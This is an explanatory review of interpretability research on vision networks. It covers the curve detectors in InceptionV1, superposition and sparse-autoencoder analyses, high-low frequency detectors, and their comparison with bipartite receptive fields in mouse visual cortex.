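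Unit 44 therefore seems to contribute to several features, including the edge detection that the survey attributed to other units. Gorton chose the examples to illustrate what the method can find and did not systematically test how common such cases are. But if many conv2d1 units resemble unit 44, a list that assigns each unit to one family will undercount the layer's edge features.

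## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers identified most of the unit families in InceptionV1 from a fairly brief look at images and weights. They studied ten units in mixed3b, the last of the five surveyed layers, much more closely. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The researchers expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them.

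Olah and colleagues concentrated on curves because they are only one step beyond edges, and few people dispute that networks contain edge detectors. Many researchers doubt that there are detectors for more complex features, such as ears or cars, and suspect that those units respond to textures or to patterns too subtle for people to notice. Curves are also easy to draw, so experimenters can vary them systematically, and the curve units are close enough to the image for researchers to trace their connections back to the pixels. The network learned to detect curves even though training rewarded only the correct category for each photograph.

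### Four claims about the units

Calling a unit a curve detector can mean several things, and "Curve Detectors" separates four claims. Causality means that the curve itself, rather than something that often accompanies curves, makes the unit respond. Generality means that the unit responds to curves of any colour, brightness or texture and over a wide range of radii. Purity means that the unit has no second function. Family means that the ten units together cover every orientation.

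Feature visualisation provides evidence for causality, because whatever appears in the final image helped to excite the unit. For the curve units, the image always contained a curve, even when the optimisation also rewarded differences between images. This second result also supports purity, because a unit that responded equally strongly to two unrelated patterns should have produced both.

General doubts about the method aside, these images show only what excites a unit most. A curve unit could also respond weakly to something unrelated, and the images would not show it. They also contain unexpected rows of short lines at right angles to the curve, which the group called combing. Combing might reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock faces, it might help to detect fur, or it might be a by-product of how the network builds its curve units. The group did not clearly favour any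 of these explanations.

### Unit 379 and 800 labelled images

To study weaker responses, the group measured curve unit 379's responses to ImageNet photographs. Its average value before ReLU is about −200, and it rises above zero in only 11% of cases. Positive values become exponentially rarer as they increase.

The photographs that activated the unit most contained curves at its preferred orientation, but many also showed clocks. To rule out that the unit was detecting clocks, the group multiplied the activity of each unit in the previous layer, mixed3a, by its weight to unit 379. The products give each input's contribution, though slightly approximately, because the connection passes through a small intermediate step with its own ReLU. The group then used feature visualisation to turn the contributions into a picture, which showed that the unit was responding to the curves in the photographs.

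Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He used four labels: a curve at the preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees away from that orientation, and no curve. Equal numbers of images came from each successive 100-wide range of response. His labels matched the responses well, with strong responses for clear curves, weak ones for curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative values for curves at the wrong orientation.

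The unit also responded to many images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve. Contribution pictures for many of these images showed faint curves that he had missed, and he reported that looking at hundreds of curves had given him after-images. The group suggested that the unit might be better than a person at finding curves. This is possible, but the contribution pictures come from the network being tested and draw on units already thought to detect curves. A second person's labels would have been a more independent check.

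Sampling equal numbers from each range also makes strong responses look far more common than they are. At realistic frequencies, most of the unit's responses are weak, and most images labelled as curves produce a weak response or none. The group thought that labelling errors explained part of this. It did not calculate what share of all curves the unit finds, because a few labelling errors among the huge number of images that produce no response would overwhelm the result.

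Instead, the group weighted each response by its size. If p(a) is the probability of a response of size a, and c(a) is the share of images at that size that contain a curve, then the share of the unit's expected output that comes from curves is

Σ a · p(a) · c(a) / Σ a · p(a)

If a unit has an activation of 1 on each of 100 images and 50 on each of two others, the two strong responses are about 2% of the cases but half of the total output. Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of unit 379's total output.

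The remaining 45% could come from missed curves, from noise or from a second function that nobody has identified. The case for purity is therefore strong for large responses and much weaker for small ones. How much this matters depends on what the next layers do. Max pooling discards a weak response when a stronger one is nearby, but small values can affect a unit that sums many inputs.

### Drawn curves and angles

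Photographs contain few clear curves, and those curves aren't labelled with their radius or angle, so the group used drawings to test whether the units respond to curves in general. A program drew curves at many orientations and degrees of curvature, and the group recorded each unit's response to every combination. The best drawings raised units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference.

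The curve detectors responded to a wider range of orientations when the curves were tighter. A tight arc turns through more directions than a shallow one, and a full circle contains curves of every orientation, so more rotated versions of a tight arc contain a stretch that activates the detector.

To test whether the units prefer curves to other shapes with suitably oriented parts, researchers showed them angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded whenever either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle looked most like that curve. When the researchers gradually rounded off the corner, the strongest response rose with each step. The units also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. They therefore clearly prefer curves, but a moderate response alone does not mean that a curve is present.

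The responses to the drawings, plotted against orientation and curvature, contained thin streaks rather than forming a smooth hill. In these streaks, barely visible changes to a drawing shifted the response by several standard deviations. The group described the units as fragile and found the same problem in the Gabor units of conv2d1. Since these tests varied only two properties, changes to individual pixels could probably have larger effects. A tuning curve therefore summarises a curve unit's average behaviour well but does not reliably predict its response to any one image.

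### Covering the orientations

To test the family claim, the group took photographs that strongly excited one curve unit, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten units. As the photographs turned, each unit's response rose and fell in a rough bell shape, and as one unit's response faded, its neighbour's grew. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature.

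The ten curve detectors are unevenly spaced by orientation, with two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller gaps on the opposite side. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart. The spacing is uneven partly because mixed3b also contains "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps. A full account of how the network represents curves therefore has to include units outside the family.

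### How the weights build a curve

Curve detectors are built from the small edge and line units of earlier layers. Some units in conv2d2 already respond to tiny curves, and prefer several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. The group thought that these units help later ones to tolerate different radii. Units in mixed3a detect larger curves. Like the conv2d2 units, they also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the group called an echo. The curve units in mixed3b have no echo.

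The weights suggest how the echo disappears. A mixed3b curve unit takes input from a 5-by-5 block of positions in mixed3a. Its weights from an early curve unit of the same orientation are positive along an arc and near zero or slightly negative elsewhere, so at each point on the arc, the unit is excited by a smaller piece of curve that runs in the right direction. Its weights from early curve units of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. When an early unit's orientation differs slightly, the positive weights are often larger towards the end of the arc where the two orientations match better.

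A simplified version of the circuit shows the effect of the negative weights. Suppose the arc crosses five positions. At each position, the unit applies a weight of 1 to an early curve unit of its own orientation and −1 to one of the opposite orientation, and the unit's bias is −1. Early units respond with 1 to their preferred curve and 0.3 to the opposite one.

| Image | Same-orientation inputs | Opposite-orientation inputs | Sum with bias | After ReLU |
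|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 5 × 1 | 5 × 0.3 | 5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Opposite curve | 5 × 0.3 | 5 × 1 | 1.5 − 5 − 1 = −4.5 | 0 |
| Opposite curve, no negative weights | 5 × 0.3 | ignored | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the negative weights, five weak responses would add up to a false one. The negative weights also reduce the response to straight lines, which resemble a shallow curve bending either way. If a line excited both early units equally, their contributions would cancel. The cancellation is less exact in InceptionV1, whose curve units respond slightly to straight edges.

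### The hand-written network

*Curve Circuits* partly tests this account with a hand-written network. According to Olah, a short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, from simple filters to curve detectors. The network has around 50,000 weights, which its builder chose without copying the trained values. Because units at different orientations use rotated copies of the same weights, the amount to explain shrinks by a factor of about 50.

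The hand-written units approximately matched InceptionV1's on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but unlike the trained units, they could not handle variations in colour and texture. InceptionV1 combines its shape units with units for colour and texture, which become more sophisticated from layer to layer. The hand-written network did not reproduce this part of the circuit.

The result therefore explains the geometry of curve detection better than it explains how curve detection works on photographs. To show that InceptionV1 itself depends on the same steps and little else, researchers would have to change or remove the corresponding weights in the trained network.

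Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. It suggests that curve units are less likely to be peculiar to InceptionV1, but similar-looking units could still be produced by different circuits.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

The curve units are unusually easy to interpret. Many other units are polysemantic, like the one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An example in the later layers suggests that the network can mix features it has already separated, so polysemantic units may not always come from a failure to tell features apart. One unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the car feature is instead spread over several units that mainly detect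 dogs.

Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves units. A layer with n units can represent at most n features at right angles to one another, so that changing one has no effect on the rest. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with n.

Suppose three units each detect a different dog feature, with an activity of 1 when that feature is present, and the network represents a car by an activity of 0.58 in all three. A unit in the next layer can detect the car by giving each input a weight of 0.58 and using a bias of −0.7. A car then produces an output of about 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, while a single dog feature produces 0.58 − 0.7, which ReLU turns into 0. Three units can therefore represent four features. However, two dog features at once produce 1.16 − 0.7 = 0.46, which is a false detection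 of a car. Superposition works well only when few of the features that share units occur together.

It also undermines studying units one at a time. In the example, looking at each unit's strongest responses would reveal three dog detectors and no car detector. In his 2020 talk, Olah listed as open questions how common polysemantic units are and whether networks contain features that researchers never notice because each is always a small part of many units.

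### Curve detectors missing from the list of units

Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find hidden features of this kind among the curve detectors. Gorton trained an autoencoder on the part of mixed3b with 5-by-5 filters, which contains the curve units, and allowed it to learn up to eight times as many combinations as there were units. Training used 5 billion samples of activity in response to ImageNet photographs.

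Gorton then tested the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves the earlier group had used. Some features closely matched known curve units. Others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps, which no single unit clearly preferred. The gaps therefore arose partly from looking only at individual units.

The autoencoder also split a double-curve unit, number 359. Of the three features most closely associated with it, two each detected one of the curves and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the idea that unit 359 combines two separate features, but it also means that the features an autoencoder finds depend on how strongly the researcher penalises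 activity.

Gorton's method assumed that each feature stays within one branch of the layer, a group of units that share a filter size. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and found that many features were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch. Curves may therefore be unusually well suited to being studied one unit or one branch at a time.

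Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a version of the sparse autoencoder to predict, from the activity for an original image alone, how mixed3b would respond to 32 versions of it, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. The prediction associated with each feature shows how the feature changes as the image turns. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, whereas a line feature also did so after 180 degrees.

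Gorton then grouped the features by similarity. The clusters largely agreed with the families that the earlier group had defined by hand, and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Gorton compared features at whichever rotation or reflection made them match best, so rotated copies were bound to cluster together. The separation between different families, such as curves and lines, is more informative, but it depends on judging a two-dimensional plot by eye.

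### Ten detectors or one continuous feature

Orientation is continuous, so there is no natural number of curve detectors, and the extra detectors may reflect how sparse autoencoders divide up activity. Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, are enough to describe a curve's angle θ exactly, as a point on a circle. However, a sparse autoencoder, like sparse coding, favours one large coefficient over two smaller ones, and therefore a separate feature for each small range of angles.

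Adding features also improves accuracy. If n features are evenly spaced around the circle and only the nearest one is active, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/n), which is 0.095 for 10 features and 0.024 for 20. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the results improved slightly as the number of features grew, up to several dozen. A large autoencoder might therefore keep dividing a common feature into finer pieces and miss rarer features.

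The effect depended on the shape of the data. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, extra features soon stopped helping the autoencoders. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case real networks resemble. For language models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that autoencoders often split a continuous feature into localised detectors, even when they reconstruct the activity well.

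Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, returned to the InceptionV1 curves with a method designed for continuous features. (Cammarata also worked on this study.) It replaces each single direction with a block of several directions:

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

Here x is the layer's activity, D_g is a set of b directions and z_g is a list of b coefficients. Only a few blocks may be active at once, but an active block can use all its directions freely. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and the pattern of coefficients indicates which version it is. For the circle, one block with two directions is enough, and the length of (cos θ, sin θ) is 1 at every angle. Fel and colleagues point out that the energy model of complex cells uses the same sum of squares to make its response independent of phase.

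Each block had 16 directions. One block responded to curves at all orientations, whereas each unit or autoencoder feature responded only to a narrow range. A drawn curve was then rotated through 360 degrees, and the block's output was split into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, 89% in total. The first wave has opposite values for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, while the second has the same value for both. A unit that combines both waves could therefore have a main peak and a smaller peak 180 degrees away. For example, 0.5 cos θ + cos 2θ is 1.5 at 0 degrees, −1 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees.

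Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features found by sparse autoencoders are an artefact of the method. Their evidence that the features belong together is good, because the block covers the whole circle even though nobody specified which units to combine. But the ten original units are still real parts of the network, with their own weights and connections to later layers. A row of units with overlapping tuning curves would also produce a closed loop in the layer's activity as a curve rotates. Bell-shaped tuning curves are sums of several waves, so the 59%, 18% and 12% do not show that the network stores orientation separately from the units. The block compactly describes what the layer represents about curves, but explaining how the network computes this still requires the individual units and weights.

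### Curvature-selective neurons in V4

Physiologists found curvature-selective neurons before anyone studied these units. The best-known examples are in macaque area V4, which lies beyond V1 and V2 on the pathway associated with recognising objects. Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor reported in 2001 and 2002 that V4 neurons respond to particular curvatures at particular positions on an object's boundary. Such a neuron might respond to a bulge at the top right of a shape but not to the same bulge at the bottom left.

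InceptionV1's curve units match this only in part. Each responds most strongly to a certain curvature and orientation, and colour has little effect, but it responds to such a curve whether the curve lies at the top of one object or the bottom of another. The units' feature maps record the curve's position in the image, not its position on the object. Fel and colleagues compare the curve block with the way V1 and V2 encode orientation, and expect a code more like V4's to appear in deeper layers of the network, but they have not yet tested this.

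*‘Artiphysiology’ reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* makes a more direct comparison. It applied the approach used on V4 neurons in rhesus monkeys to individual units in AlexNet, and reports similar tuning to shape. This is a better test than comparing feature visualisations with published drawings of neurons' preferences, because it tests units and neurons in the same way. The ten InceptionV1 units have not been through the same comparison.

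Combing may be another parallel. Researchers applied a method similar to feature visualisation to a macaque V4 neuron, and one of the images that activated it most strongly was a round shape with lines sticking outwards. The researchers studying InceptionV1 noticed that this resembled their own images, but considered it weak evidence because it comes from a single neuron and nobody knows why combing occurs in the network.

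Curvature selectivity also occurs outside V4. *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex* (Citti and Liontou, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of curvature-sensitive cells in V1, with receptive fields based on Gabor-type filters and connections between cells within the area. Hubel and Wiesel's end-stopped cells could contribute to this selectivity, because a long straight line extends into the regions that suppress such a cell, whereas a curve bends away from the cell's preferred orientation before it reaches them. Curve units in mixed3b are therefore not enough to match that layer to V4.

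The wiring is even harder to compare. Researchers can see from InceptionV1's weights that its curve units combine smaller curves of the same orientation and subtract opposite ones. Recordings of V4 neurons show which shapes the neurons prefer, but several arrangements of inputs could produce a preference for curves.

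## High-low frequency detectors in networks and in mouse visual cortex

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and a coarse or smooth pattern on the other. Unlike selectivity for curves, this preference was found first in image classifiers, and neuroscientists later reported a similar arrangement in the visual cortex of mice.

The name refers to spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles within a given distance. Feathers and woven cloth contain a lot of high-frequency detail, while an out-of-focus background has mostly low frequencies.

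### Fifteen units that compare textures

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) identified fifteen high-low frequency detectors among the 256 units in mixed3a, the layer before InceptionV1's main curve detectors. They had not expected to find them. A person could guess in advance that a vision system might detect edges and curves, so researchers who succeed with those features may still be able to understand only the parts of a network that match their intuitions. High-low frequency detectors let them try the same methods on a less obvious feature.

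Feature visualisations of these units show a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For unit 136, the researchers also optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. The contrast between fine and coarse remained in every image.

The photographs that most strongly activated unit 136 often showed a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone, the small feathers on a hummingbird's head or the dotted rubber pointing stick on a laptop keyboard. But the unit also responded to changes of texture where no object ends, such as the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

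To measure the units' preferences more systematically, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with a fine half and a coarse half. They varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees. The range is a full circle because turning the image by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides.

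### One fine component and one coarse component

A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction. It could also take units that respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction and place the two kinds on opposite sides, which is the design the weights support.

Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to unit 110 come from two groups of units. Units in one group excite the detector when they respond on the left and inhibit it when they respond on the right, and units in the other group do the reverse. Detectors with other orientations have a different spatial pattern of weights, but the same two groups of units.

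Schubert and colleagues checked this grouping with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights as a sum of a few simple patterns. If Wₖ(i, p) is the weight from conv2d2 unit i at position p to detector k, the approximation is

Wₖ(i, p) ≈ h(i) · Hₖ(p) + l(i) · Lₖ(p)

The nonnegative numbers h(i) and l(i) specify how much unit i contributes to each of two components. Hₖ(p) and Lₖ(p), which can be positive or negative, specify how detector k uses each component at position p. The detectors share h and l, but each has its own spatial patterns Hₖ and Lₖ.

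An invented example with four earlier units and two positions shows how this works:

| Earlier unit | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Units A and B form one component, with contributions of 0.9 and 0.6 and a spatial pattern of (1, −1). Units C and D form the other, with contributions of 0.4 and 0.2 and a pattern of (−1, 1). If negative contributions were allowed, a single component could reproduce the whole table. Because the method does not allow them, it separates units with opposite effects whatever those units detect, so finding two components is not surprising in itself. It is more informative that the same components apply to all fifteen detectors and that each has a clear interpretation.

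Optimising an image to excite one component produced a general fine texture, while optimising for the other produced a coarse one. The researchers also tested both components with synthetic patterns of a single frequency at different angles. One component responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and orientation had little effect on either.

Suppose a detector gives fine texture a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and coarse texture the opposite weights. If each component responds with 1 to its own kind of texture and 0 to anything else, the detector's responses are:

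| Left side | Right side | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Fine | Blank | 1 | 1 |
| Fine | Fine | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

This is the same kind of subtraction that a Sobel filter performs, but on texture instead of brightness. Schubert and colleagues noticed that the real weights also follow the Sobel filter's 1, 2, 1 pattern along each column.

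InceptionV1's design may make the components look unusually clean. Signals from conv2d2 reach these detectors through an intermediate step with fewer units, so the researchers calculated each connection by multiplying two sets of weights, and that product already resembles a factorisation. However, they found similar components in other networks without this step.

The two components also leave out some details. The fine component responds weakly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear on the fine side of the feature visualisations. Unit 181 in conv2d2 already detects a contrast between textures. If detector 70 used that spatial structure, its weights from unit 181 should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they follow the pattern of the fine component, perhaps because unit 181 responds more strongly to fine patterns in general.

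### How boundary detectors use them

Some units in the next layer, mixed3b, detect the boundary between two objects or between an object and its background. They combine several cues. For example, unit 345, which detects vertical boundaries, receives positive input from edge units, colour-contrast units, units that detect the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors.

Combining cues helps locate an object's boundary because each cue can mislead. A feathered bird has brightness edges all over its body, so an edge alone doesn't show where the bird ends. A change from fine feathers to a blurred background is better evidence, but a similar change occurs at the edge of a watermark.

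Unit 345 receives strong positive input from detectors of fine texture on the left and from those of fine texture on the right, so it responds to a vertical boundary whichever side is finer. In the example above, adding the detector to its mirror image would give 2 for both fine-coarse and coarse-fine, and 0 for a uniform texture. Complex Gabor units in conv2d1 become tolerant of polarity in the same way, by adding filters of opposite sign.

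Negative weights also let a high-low frequency detector inhibit a later unit at places where the object should continue without a break. Unit 314, which detects a pair of boundaries, receives positive input from texture changes at some angles and negative input from changes at others.

To find which units use the fifteen detectors most, Schubert and colleagues ranked mixed3b units by the overall size of their weights from the whole family. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries, the most common use in the ranking. Others respond to bumps, lines, curves, textures or an hourglass shape. The ranking measures only the size of the weights, so switching off the fifteen detectors and recording how the boundary units' responses change would test more directly how much the detectors matter.

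### High-low frequency detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found individual units with the same preference in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The units were about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% of the way through InceptionV4 and InceptionV1, measured as the layer's index divided by the network's total number of layers. Each network had its own family of these units, which covered all orientations.

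The close agreement in depth is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers and a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than 12 percentage points. The result does show that the detectors tend to appear after simple edges and before most object parts.

The wiring was also similar. Schubert and colleagues factorised the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3, and in each found one fine and one coarse component with nearly opposite spatial patterns. This is stronger evidence of a shared feature than similar feature visualisations alone.

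These networks still have a great deal in common, including training on photographs. Cameras often blur the background behind a subject, an effect called bokeh, so this cue is useful to a network trained on photographs. Schubert and colleagues also found a few candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, but it too was trained on photographs. They expected most practical image collections to produce the detectors, but acknowledged that an artificial collection might not. They also speculated that natural vision systems might use differences in frequency.

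### Recording mouse neurons and building a digital twin

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) started from a search for invariances rather than from the network units. Invariances are changes to an image that leave a neuron's response strong. The classic example is a complex cell's tolerance of phase. Most earlier experiments had used gratings or familiar objects to test only kinds of tolerance that researchers had thought of in advance. Ding and colleagues wanted a method that could also find unexpected ones.

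Researchers recorded from V1 in awake mice that could run on a treadmill while their heads stayed still. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. A laser microscope measured this glow in thousands of neurons at once in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex.

Each mouse saw 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second apiece. The researchers kept 100 of these photographs out of the training data and showed them ten times each to measure how consistently each neuron responded. They also recorded the animal's running speed, pupil size and eye position.

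Overnight, the researchers trained a convolutional network to predict the recorded responses. Three convolutional layers compute one set of features for all the recorded neurons. For each neuron, the network learns which position in the image to use and how to weight the features there. Other parts of the network correct for eye movements and for changes in responsiveness related to running and pupil size. The researchers trained four copies from different starting weights and averaged their predictions.

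They call the result a digital twin, because it lets them test far more images than they could show to a living animal. The twin's median noise-normalised correlation was 0.71 on the 100 photographs held back from training, across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, which is similar to other leading models of mouse V1. Squaring 0.71 gives 0.50, so for a typical neuron the twin accounts for about half of the variation that a perfect model could predict. Conclusions about individual neurons therefore need to be checked in the animal.

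### Twenty images for each neuron

Ding and colleagues first used the twin to find each neuron's "most exciting input". This is feature visualisation applied to a model of a biological neuron.

One image shows what a neuron prefers but not which changes it tolerates. The researchers therefore made 20 "varied exciting inputs" for each neuron, which had to look as different as possible while still producing strong responses. They began with 20 noisy copies of the most exciting image and minimised

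L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85% of r*. An image at 80% adds 0.05 to the sum, and one at 90% adds nothing. The second term rewards differences between the images, with weight λ.

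The second term uses only the smallest distance among the 190 pairs of images, which forces the program to keep separating the most similar pair. With the average distance, the program could have produced two clusters of near-copies that lay far apart.

Ding and colleagues checked the method on simulated cells whose tolerances they knew. For simple cells, it produced 20 nearly identical Gabor patterns. For complex cells, it produced Gabor patterns with the same orientation and width but different phases, as the energy model predicts.

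Some mouse neurons gave results similar to those of the simulated simple cells, and a few resembled complex cells. Others responded to crops taken from anywhere in a particular texture. For many neurons, however, the images varied in one part of the receptive field and stayed almost the same in the rest. The researchers called these neurons bipartite, or two-part.

They also measured how different each neuron's 20 images were from one another, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The mouse neurons spread continuously along this scale, so the names are convenient descriptions and don't mark cleanly separate types.

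### Replaying the images to the same mice

The next day, the researchers showed each mouse the synthetic images they had made for it. They found each neuron again by its position in a three-dimensional scan of the tissue, and checked that it still responded similarly to the repeated photographs. On average, 56% of the chosen neurons passed these checks and a visual inspection.

Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image. The twin had predicted at least 85%, but the images still excited their target neurons strongly, and more than images made for other neurons did.

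Ding and colleagues tested whether the neurons responded to the varied images simply because those images were all so close to the best image. They made control images that were closer to the best image in pixel values than any of the varied ones. Images with random changes produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and similar-looking patches of photographs produced 63%. Closeness to the best image therefore does not explain the neurons' responses, and the neurons tolerate only particular changes.

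The mouse's eyesight is good enough for V1 as a whole to register the differences between the varied images, even though the target neuron hardly responds to them. The researchers showed pairs of these images and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart using the activity of the whole recorded population. For the median pair, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Two-part receptive fields

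The two-part pattern was at first only an impression from looking at images. To test it, Ding and colleagues built images from the formula

image = V · T + F · M

M is the neuron's most exciting image, and T is a texture optimised for that neuron. V and F are masks that cover separate parts of the receptive field, the variable part and the fixed part. The fixed part always shows the same piece of M. The variable part shows a different random crop of T in each image.

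For comparison, the researchers made uniform texture images by filling the whole receptive field with random crops of one optimised texture. These would excite a neuron that tolerated shifts across its whole receptive field. When the researchers showed both kinds of image to the mice, the two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, and the uniform textures 31%.

The comparison somewhat favours the two-part images because their fixed part comes from an image already known to excite the neuron. If that part is very large, it could produce a strong response by itself. However, responses stayed strong when the researchers excluded neurons dominated by the fixed part, so this advantage does not explain the result.

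Both parts contribute to the response, but not equally. Covering the fixed part of the most exciting image reduced the response to 74%, while covering the variable part reduced it to 33%. These figures probably understate each part's importance, because the masks' softened edges left some of the covered region visible. The response also depended on what each part contained. In the two-part images, responses fell to 55% when the researchers put random patches of photographs in the fixed part, and to 74% when they used another neuron's texture in the variable part.

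In nine of the fourteen mice, the researchers deliberately tested neurons with high tolerance. In the other five, they chose at random from the neurons that responded reliably and that the twin predicted well, which were about 79% of those imaged. The main findings also held in these five mice.

The researchers also considered whether the microscope had mixed signals from neighbouring cells, which could make one neuron appear to have two receptive fields. Recordings with fine electrodes in six more mice gave similar results, and neurons with more signs of contamination did not have more clearly two-part receptive fields. Neither eye movements nor the usual centre-surround arrangement accounted for the pattern.

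### Fine texture and object boundaries in mouse V1

In 76.5% of the neurons, the variable part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part, a difference that links them to InceptionV1's detectors. (A figure caption in the article gives 77.0%, with 4.8% showing the opposite.) Simulated simple and complex cells put through the same procedure showed at most a marginal difference.

Ding and colleagues then replaced one part of each neuron's best image with patches from photographs and calculated the twin's responses. Higher frequencies in the fixed part went with weaker responses for 79% of neurons, and higher frequencies in the variable part went with stronger responses for 65%. However, the median correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09. Frequency alone therefore accounts for only 1 or 2% of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted responses, and the particular pattern must matter much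 more.

The researchers also tested whether the division within a receptive field matches the outlines of objects, using photographs of birds in which people had marked the bird's pixels. For 51.4% of the neurons, the patches that most excited the neuron lined up better with the two parts than random patches did, with the variable part on the bird and the fixed part on the background. Another 4.9% showed the reverse.

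A bird differs from its background in many ways, so the researchers replaced both with striped patterns while keeping the bird's outline. The stripes inside and outside the outline differed in frequency, orientation, both or neither. For 99.1% of neurons, the image that drew the strongest response from the twin contained a boundary, compared with about 75% expected by chance, since three of the four kinds of image contained one. The boundary was in frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single uniform set of stripes, which makes the mouse neurons' preference for boundaries more striking.

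These frequency and boundary results are predictions from the twin. The researchers showed the mice the varied images and the two-part images, but not the bird photographs or the striped versions. In *How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release about the study, co-author Alexander Ecker said that "the predicted best images are not fantasies of our AI model". These experiments support that statement, but they do not directly test whether the neurons help to separate objects from backgrounds. Testing that would require recordings with boundary images and, ideally, a task in which the mouse has to find an object.

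### How close the parallel is

Ding and colleagues compare their neurons with the units that Schubert and colleagues described. Both tend to prefer higher frequencies on one side and lower frequencies on the other. Based on these similar responses, Ding and colleagues suggest that biological and artificial vision may share this way of detecting boundaries.

Ding and colleagues made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, a preprint posted on bioRxiv in April 2025. Its abstract stated that similar patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The main text cited Schubert and colleagues in support, and the abstract of the published article omits the claim. Neither main text reports an experiment that applied the mouse procedure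 to the units of an image classifier.

Such an experiment should be feasible, because Ding and colleagues adapted their procedure from a method for studying artificial units. Researchers could generate 20 varied images for each of the fifteen mixed3a units, fit the two-part model and compare the results with those from mice. The diverse feature visualisations of unit 136 already provide some of this evidence. They show that the frequency contrast persists, but not how much the pattern on each side can change.

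In InceptionV1, the circuit's fine and coarse components both respond to texture in general, so a high-low frequency detector may tolerate changes on both sides. The mouse neurons tolerate shifts in the textured part but need a particular pattern in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues tried a model that allowed both parts to vary, and according to the preprint, its images produced only 69% of the predicted response to the two-part images. The network units and mouse neurons could therefore both prefer a frequency contrast but differ in the changes they tolerate, and this tolerance was the main subject of the mouse study.

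The method could also bias the comparison, because the digital twin is itself a convolutional network and might favour patterns that such networks represent easily. Replaying the images reduces this concern for the two-part structure, and the varied images stayed similar when the researchers used a different network design. The concern is greater for the frequency and boundary findings, which rely more heavily on the twin's predictions.

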